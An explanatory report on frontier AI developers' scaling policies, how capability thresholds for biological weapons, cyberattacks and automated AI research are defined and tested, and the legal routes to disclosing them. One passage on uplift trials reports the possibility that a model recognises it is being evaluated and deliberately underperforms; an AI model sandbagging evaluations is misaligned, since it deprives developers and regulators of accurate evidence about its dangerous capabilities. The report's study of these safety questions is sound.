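# Company Scaling Policies and Legal Duties to Disclose AI Capability Thresholds

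## What scaling policies and capability thresholds are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published documents that name abilities they would consider dangerous in a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe what the company will do when a model acquires one. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. "Scaling policy" is the general term for all of them, and "scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable.

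Much of what outsiders know about dangerous abilities in the newest models comes from scaling policies and the reports companies publish under them. Companies began adopting the policies and publishing the reports voluntarily. Governments have since begun to ask for some of the same information through agreements and laws, and people disagree about how much the legal duties add.

### If a model can do X, then we do Y

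A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. In a scaling policy, a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain threshold. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its first policy, called such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments".

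*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, but few people have that expertise. A language model that guided an amateur through the laboratory protocols would remove part of that barrier. METR argued that once a model can do this, its developer must ensure that users, including the company's own staff, cannot get the model's help with weapons, either because the model refuses or because the company restricts and monitors its use. METR also argued that the developer's security must be strong enough to prevent any malicious actor from stealing the weights or otherwise getting round the restrictions.

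A developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even internally. If its security is inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves. A developer that can both prevent misuse and secure the weights can keep deploying the model. METR saw good reason to allow this because the same abilities would probably be very useful in medical research.

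METR wanted a company's scaling policy to set a capability threshold and a response to crossing it. It also wanted the policy to explain how the company would test for early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause if its protections could not catch up, and how outsiders could verify that it was keeping its commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both set their first biological threshold at roughly the point where a model gives real help to people with basic technical training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this level "High" and requires safeguards before deploying a model that reaches it. The higher "Critical" level covers, for instance, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.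 Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safeguards for the first threshold are filters on the model, access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and continual attempts to find ways past the filters.

Companies have not always committed to the "then" part of these if-then promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The two are nearly the same for models that could help novices with biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ more at higher thresholds. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights now appears only among the industry recommendations. Readers of any scaling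 policy therefore need to check whether each measure is a company commitment or only a recommendation.

### Origin and spread

Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Anthropic later credited the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in ARC Evals, with first suggesting the idea.

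That first policy borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2. A model at this level might offer weapons-related information that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic did not define level 4 but committed to do so before training a level 3 model. It also committed to pause scaling whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the required safety procedures.

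OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risks from low to critical, linked to METR's post, and encouraged other companies to do something similar. The framework allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's version uses "Critical Capability Levels", which the company sets by identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a given path.

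By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA alongside the first three. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only those nine are scaling policies in the strict sense of rules that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Cohere's framework, one of the other three, deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

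Companies also keep revising these policies. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and still listed the July version as current in early December. OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again by August 2026.

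### Four things a company can disclose

When a company "discloses a capability threshold", it may be disclosing any of four things. In the biological case they are:

1. The definition. Does the threshold lie at helping a novice copy a known weapon, or at helping an expert design a new one?
2. The test results. How well did the model do at, say, troubleshooting the laboratory work?
3. The threshold determination, which is the company's formal judgment that a model, or its rate of progress, has or has not met the threshold.
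4. The safeguards that followed.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes considerable judgment as well as test results. OpenAI starts with automated tests, which for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Staff compile the results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats a high score as a sign that a model may have crossed the threshold, and the group weighs it against everything else it knows, including how sound the tests are. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

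Anthropic has described how hard it can be to tell whether a model has met a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In cases like this it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Other companies have done much the same. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Strong safeguards on a model are therefore poor evidence that its developer has judged the threshold met.

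Companies sometimes publish their judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. A negative determination can also be informative, especially when the company explains its uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and rested on more subjective assessments than it would like.

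A company can also base a determination on its overall progress rather than on a single model. Anthropic's automated research threshold covers AI that can replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In November 2026, the company declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since one concerns a model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Someone who had read only one of the two documents would have got the wrong impression.

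The Mythos 5.2 judgment appeared in a system card, which a developer publishes with one model to report its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risks of all its covered models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes unreleased models, which matters because a model can be dangerous inside a company before any customer uses it.

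Even a fairly generous promise to publish can cover the four things unevenly. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying the model. It promises information about safeguards only for models beyond the High threshold, and it may redact or summarise both results and safeguards. If OpenAI judges that a model falls just short of High on biology, the public should get the tests and the reasoning but may learn nothing about the safeguards.

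### Three routes to disclosure

Outsiders learn about thresholds in three main ways. The first is through the company's own policy and the reports made under it. The company writes the policy and can change it. Anthropic, for example, describes its policy as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document".

An external commitment is a promise that a company makes to a government or another outside party without being required to by statute. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies. Breaking such a promise is not illegal, but it may embarrass a company in front of a government it has to deal with.

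Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give specified information to the public or to a regulator, with a penalty for failure. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act both impose such a duty. Laws of this kind often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in operations, to decide which models they cover. Compute stands in for capability because it is much easier to measure, but a model can exceed the threshold without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

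The routes overlap in practice because a company may publish a policy voluntarily, promise a government that it will keep one, and then be required by law to have one. Anthropic tries to keep them separate by handling legal duties that go beyond its voluntary policy in other documents. METR never considered voluntary policies sufficient. A month after publishing its 2023 text, it revised a passage because readers worried that it seemed to recommend scaling policies in place of regulation. In the revised passage, METR states that it does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

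It also matters who gets the information. If a company tells the public, researchers, journalists and rivals can check its claims against the model's behavior, which they can't do if it only tells a regulator in confidence. Confidentiality may still be desirable, because a full account of which laboratory steps a model can explain, and which tricks defeat its filters, would help someone trying to build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both cite safety as a reason for redacting what they publish. They also cite intellectual property, which protects the company rather than the public.

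External review makes the public less reliant on the company's word. An outside body examines evidence that the public cannot see and publishes its assessment of the developer's risk claims, although the public still has to trust the reviewer.

Two tests apply to every route: how detailed the information is, and what happens if it is missing, false or ignored. Outsiders learn almost nothing from a statement that a model "underwent biological safety testing", but an expert who had the threshold, the results and the company's reasons could dispute the determination. On the second test, a company might check whether a model can help people make weapons and publish nothing. It might report that the model did badly when it did well. Or it might truthfully announce that the model has met the threshold and then release it without the promised filters, which a penalty for staying silent would not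 address.

Company policies tend to be stronger on detail than on consequences for breaches. OpenAI's framework covers thresholds and safeguards over many pages, but OpenAI itself investigates reported breaches and decides how to correct them. Williams and Freund similarly criticize Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and choosing what to redact. Laws can instead be weak on detail. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer define the thresholds, including how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

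## How a capability threshold is defined and tested

Developers write their own capability thresholds, so an outsider can hold a company only to its own wording, and only if someone can measure what it describes. Companies have come closer to a measurable definition for AI research than for biological weapons, but Anthropic still reworded its AI research threshold twice between February and July 2026.

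### The current thresholds

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Google DeepMind sets its own in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its April 2025 framework, but two weeks later it judged Astra against the existing thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected the three companies' wording in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to propose common thresholds.

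| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
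| New biological weapons | Stands in for scarce world-class experts, so that a well-funded team can manage without them | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle without people | No separate level |
| Faster AI progress | Doubles the rate of progress, plausibly through automation | Delivers a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated progress from historical rates |

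At the lower biological level, Google DeepMind is worried about much the same people as the other two companies, but the three differ over what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for its lower threshold. A fixed baseline matters because each new model may add only a little danger to the one before. A company that compared its latest model only with what was already on the market might never find a significant increase, even if AI had become much more dangerous since 2021.

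Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, whereas the other two depend on what the model can do. Expected harm depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack, so a company could agree that its model coaches novices well and still conclude that the model was below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues found the same difference for cyberattacks, where a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. In April, Google DeepMind added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. This level should cover more models, but the company still has to judge the harm.

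Anthropic defines its threshold for new weapons much more specifically. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if it lets that team design and deploy a new agent when, in a world whose best AI models dated from 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

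Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had conceded in April, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, that "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons if the previous threshold was taken at face value. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that missed the risks it cared about, and said it would probably revise the text. The revision is defensible, since a threshold that most recent models meet doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones. But someone holding Anthropic to the old text would have concluded, contrary to Anthropic, that these models had crossed the threshold.

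### Doubling the rate of progress

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's automated research threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at "competitive costs", by which Anthropic means within a factor of five. If those employees cost a billion dollars a year, models that could do all their work for four billion would count. This condition would not be met if the models could do everything except decide which experiments were worth running, however cheap they were.

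Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of "any team" improving AI capabilities at Google, at roughly comparable cost. The four-billion-dollar system would probably be too expensive to qualify. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might meet the first definition long before the second.

The second way to meet Anthropic's threshold is what the company calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

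Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer uses 3 times as much computation each year and also becomes 3 times as efficient in using it, so a normal year's progress is worth a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in computation. These gains compound, so a developer that doubled its rate of progress would achieve a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase in a single year.

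Doubling researchers' productivity is a different and easier task. Suppose computation still grows threefold a year and automation affects only efficiency. To reach 81, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in one year, equal to three ordinary years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers who did twice as much work would still fall short. They might not even double the efficiency gains, because they would need computers to run the extra experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work among the factors that could dampen any acceleration.

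Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. It also replaced the fixed 2018 to 2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to the research.

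Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a lower threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that this threshold had been reached. Version 3.4 has no equivalent, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

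### When AI does more but progress stays the same

AI could well speed up research dramatically while something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays constant. The April wording did not make clear whether the company would then have met the threshold.

Suppose a company's progress has been running at 9× a year, and a chip shortage would have cut it to 3×, but AI tools keep it at 9×. Without AI, the company would need two years to make the same progress, since 3 × 3 is 9. Under the April wording, the company has doubled its rate of progress.

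Under version 3.4, the company in the example has not reached the threshold. Anthropic now requires progress to be double the rate it would expect without AI and also double the fastest sustained rate it observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. If that earlier rate was 9×, the company would need 81× (9 × 9). Anthropic also tightened the last condition, which now requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In version 3.2, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, it was enough that the trend "could" do so.

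Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI ever faster. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect progress to continue as before. The July wording is also somewhat easier to check, because people can look up a past rate of progress but can't observe the progress a company would have made without AI.

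However, the change has a drawback. In the example, half of the company's progress depends on AI, but the overall rate would not reveal this. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and this could happen at any speed of progress. The balance might also not last. If the chip shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 9× to 81×. A company that expected this jump would have to count it, because the threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November based on expectations of this kind. But if a company did not foresee the jump, it would have nothing to report until it happened.

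### Matching evidence to a threshold

No test directly measures whether a model would enable a novice to carry out a biological attack. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. A high score on one test can therefore mean little. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage and a 1% chance of getting through the delivery stage. A model that made success at planning certain would double the chance of a successful attack, but that chance still could not exceed 1%.

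The calculation can also underestimate the risk if it considers only one way to complete a stage. If there are two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of success, someone who can try both has a 19% chance. Anterola and colleagues also think that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are lowering the practical barriers, so today's bottlenecks may not last long.

Existing benchmarks mostly cover the early stages, where information is the main obstacle. Models have nearly reached the maximum score on OpenAI's long-form questions on planning. They still have room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on it, against roughly 22% for human experts, yet Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI described the same model's biological uplift as "modest". There is much less evidence about the later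 stages, and no record of real attacks against which to check predictions.

An uplift trial addresses the question more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Anterola and colleagues regard Anthropic's trials as the most relevant evidence available. People using Claude Opus 4 produced laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2× level that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

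Neither the gap between 1.97 and 2 nor the later decline supports a strong conclusion, because the trials were small and the figures came without confidence intervals. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hold back, which would make a more capable model look less helpful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives this possibility its own heading, "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", in its biological, chemical and nuclear section.

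A company can use its own work as evidence of a model's ability to do AI research, which it cannot do for weapons. Google DeepMind says it may consider how much AI is speeding up its research, in addition to formal tests. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to try harder than Google does to get a model to do AI research, but may well try harder to misuse one.

Chan and colleagues recommend that a company track several measures together because each has weaknesses. Benchmarks mainly test software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose research ideas, and it is unclear how far a high score carries over into everyday work. Staff surveys are easy to add, while randomised trials that compare people with AI take much more effort. A company could also record how researchers spend their time, how many it employs, and how it divides research spending between people and computing.

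Survey results are especially easy to misread when applied to Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic has said it is not measuring productivity. If every engineer reported getting twice as much done, the company would still have to estimate how much faster its models were improving as a result.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing. Its staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic committed to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if they could not make that case. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will settle the matter, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. Google DeepMind likewise expects its assessments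 to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools before it was sure that the model had those capabilities. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

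### Counting operations instead

Lawmakers have largely avoided these difficulties by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. An auditor could check the figure against records of which chips ran and for how long, and neither step requires recruiting novices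 or deciding what "significant help" means.

The weakness of a fixed threshold is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. At Anthropic's illustrative figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, barely above the European threshold, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, below both thresholds. A legislature that never updated its number would gradually exempt more dangerous models.

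Computation works better as a signal to start testing. Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model represented a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. It also did so after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because it had no good way to measure them. The compute figure determined only when Anthropic tested a model, and Anthropic still used the test results to decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

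### A common floor for the industry

Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that outsiders can check and compare across companies. They propose a common minimum, measured the same way at every company, and would let each company set a stricter threshold. How much of this they achieve depends on the evidence in each field.

The most concrete of the proposed thresholds is for AI research. A model crosses it by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An auditor would divide the rise in score between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compare the result with the trend over a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed because if the auditor kept adding recent data, steady acceleration would raise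 the trend and might never show up as a break from it.

They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, using Anthropic's own version of the index. The score had risen from 145 to 161 in the 134 days since Claude Opus 4.5, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

But 2.66 times the normal rate is more than double, and doubling is Anthropic's own standard. Anterola and colleagues reconcile the two by looking at total extra progress. Progress at five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year adds one normal year of extra progress, as does progress at twice the normal rate for a full year. By this measure, the 134 days before Mythos Preview added about 220 days of extra progress, still less than a year. However, Anthropic can declare its threshold met as soon as it expects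 the doubling, so the proposed floor would be triggered later than the policy it is meant to underpin.

The index also can't be updated until a model appears, by which time the company may already be using that model to build the next one. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that external audits may be necessary. The index also doesn't show whether automation caused the acceleration, but they argue that unusually fast progress would justify extra precautions whatever the cause, since other dangers would arrive sooner too. That is a good reason to have a threshold for speed, but such a threshold would differ from Anthropic's, which requires a plausible link to automation. Their paper also uses the wording from version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had revised in version 3.4, twelve days before the paper's date.

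Anterola and colleagues would set the floor for cyberattacks at any complete success in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, so both meet it. They also estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime losses, and that limiting access to vetted customers would reduce this to about $0.3 billion.

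The useful idea here is that the danger depends on who can use the model as well as what it can do. The figures deserve little weight, since Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose many of the inputs for illustration. About $50 billion of the $68 billion would remain even for a model that never completed the simulated attack, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simpler crimes. The dollar figure is therefore a rather poor measure of the ability that the floor is supposed to test.

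Anterola and colleagues could not set a biological floor because they found no test that covers every stage of an attack, still has room for higher scores and is accepted across the field. The companies' wording at the lower level is already similar enough to support a common floor. Once experts have produced estimates for each stage, the researchers suggest, the floor might, for instance, be set at a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, driven by gains at the stages that currently hold attackers back. Until those estimates exist, each company would still judge its own models much as it does now, even if the companies agreed on common wording.

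### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text.

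Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word in a text, and a lower score is better. The model gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To calculate perplexity, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to each word or piece that actually came next, averages these logarithms, reverses the sign and raises *e* to the result. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between eight equally likely words. Measuring perplexity is quicker, less expensive and easier to repeat than running an uplift trial.

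Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer might make a model worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its other abilities.

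Kaplan also argued that limits on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable. The objection has some support, because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning when it slowed down in August over the risks from its newest models.

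## Why companies' own policies became a main source of this information

A developer may use a new model inside the company long before releasing it, and may never release it. During that time, only the developer has the model, the test results and the records of how staff use it. The developer also knows what data it trained the model on and what safety problems came up during development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that much of this information stays undisclosed.

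Outsiders can learn more about a model once it is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources they can then use. None of these is available for a model that stays inside the company. Even after a release, outsiders usually test a different version from the one the developer tested. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research and give customers a version with refusals and filters. An outsider who fails to get weapons advice from the public version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are working.

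In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, but kept the model from general release. Without the announcement, the public could probably have learned of this capability only through a leak.

Regulators start with much the same information as the public. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. They also describe a circular problem in which a regulator may need to know how much computation went into an unreleased model, or what the model can do, to show that a law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A power to ask questions is therefore of limited use unless developers also have to disclose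 information without being asked.

### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had such a duty. On 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic's first policy took effect, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The reports had to cover training plans, who held the model weights, how the companies protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include results from any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication.

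The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Secretary set other conditions. Commerce sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, and proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have had to notify the department each quarter, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, and possibly none, because all or virtually all models then in use were below the threshold.

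The proposed rule contained something close to a capability threshold. It defined the models of concern partly by what they could do, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological weapons, and a model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards. But the topics companies would have had to report on did not include their own judgment of whether a model fitted that description, so officials would have had to decide this themselves from the test results.

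METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the plan but noted that the order's list of dangerous capabilities appeared in the department's explanation and not in the rule itself. METR asked for the list to be put back in the rule. It also suggested asking for the results of uplift studies and for internal surveys of how much staff expected AI progress to speed up in the next year. METR objected to a phrase about measures "to improve performance" on red-team tests, because a better score on some tests means a more dangerous model.

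The Commerce Department would have kept the answers confidential. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law it relied on, bars publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Even if the rule had survived, the public would still have learned about thresholds mainly from the companies.

The rule did not get that far. In mid-November 2024, AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House later told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later, he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the order, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

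The duty might not have lasted in any case. The Defense Production Act lets a president collect information to study the industries that support national defence. Commerce therefore had to justify its questions about biological weapons as preparing the defence industry for hostile uses of AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had no statutory authority for parts of his order. A law written specifically to require these disclosures would have been less open to this objection.

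European duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 that September. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a June 2026 federal order expanded oversight of frontier models on a voluntary basis. Scaling policies predate all of these measures, and for much of 2025, those policies and companies' promises to governments provided most of the information outsiders had.

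### Why a company would publish, and why it wouldn't

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one motive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

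Companies copy each other's published safety methods and compete to look responsible, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Detailed public analyses of risk also help society oversee the companies. Publishing can also influence legislation. In the same essay, Amodei outlines a possible federal law and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the law's principles. A company that already does what a law would require also has less reason to fear it.

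Scaling policies spread quickly after Anthropic's first one, which fits this account reasonably well. However, companies had also promised governments in Seoul to publish safety policies, so competition for staff can't fully explain the spread. The recruiting evidence is also Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

A more basic limit on such competition may be that recruits can see whether a company has a policy, but not whether its biological tests were any good or whether its staff talked themselves out of finding that a model had crossed a threshold. The race is therefore likely to produce more policies than unwelcome findings. Amodei concedes that the race works best when the company that is ahead leads it, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, though he says pushing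 for public rules was always part of the plan.

Companies have at least as much reason to withhold this information as to disclose it. They already redact their reports to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers. A company that announces its model could help a novice build a weapon also creates a written record that it knew of the danger, which a plaintiff's lawyer would quote after an attack.

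Disclosure also brings publicity. Sam Altman described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing", a remark that Ding (2026) discusses in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Whether or not the remark was fair, a model that is dangerous because it finds software flaws is also very good with software. Announcing that it has met a threshold can therefore attract customers as well as critics, and competitors will also notice.

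In Ding's mathematical model, a laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others defend themselves, but a rival may also take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is making progress, and speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when this happens, so it stays silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, laboratories that are ahead report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others report 28%. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings.

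Rewarding laboratories for reporting does not necessarily help. When Ding raises the reward, the reporting rates rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in the model, because the laboratory would also suffer from an accident and warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

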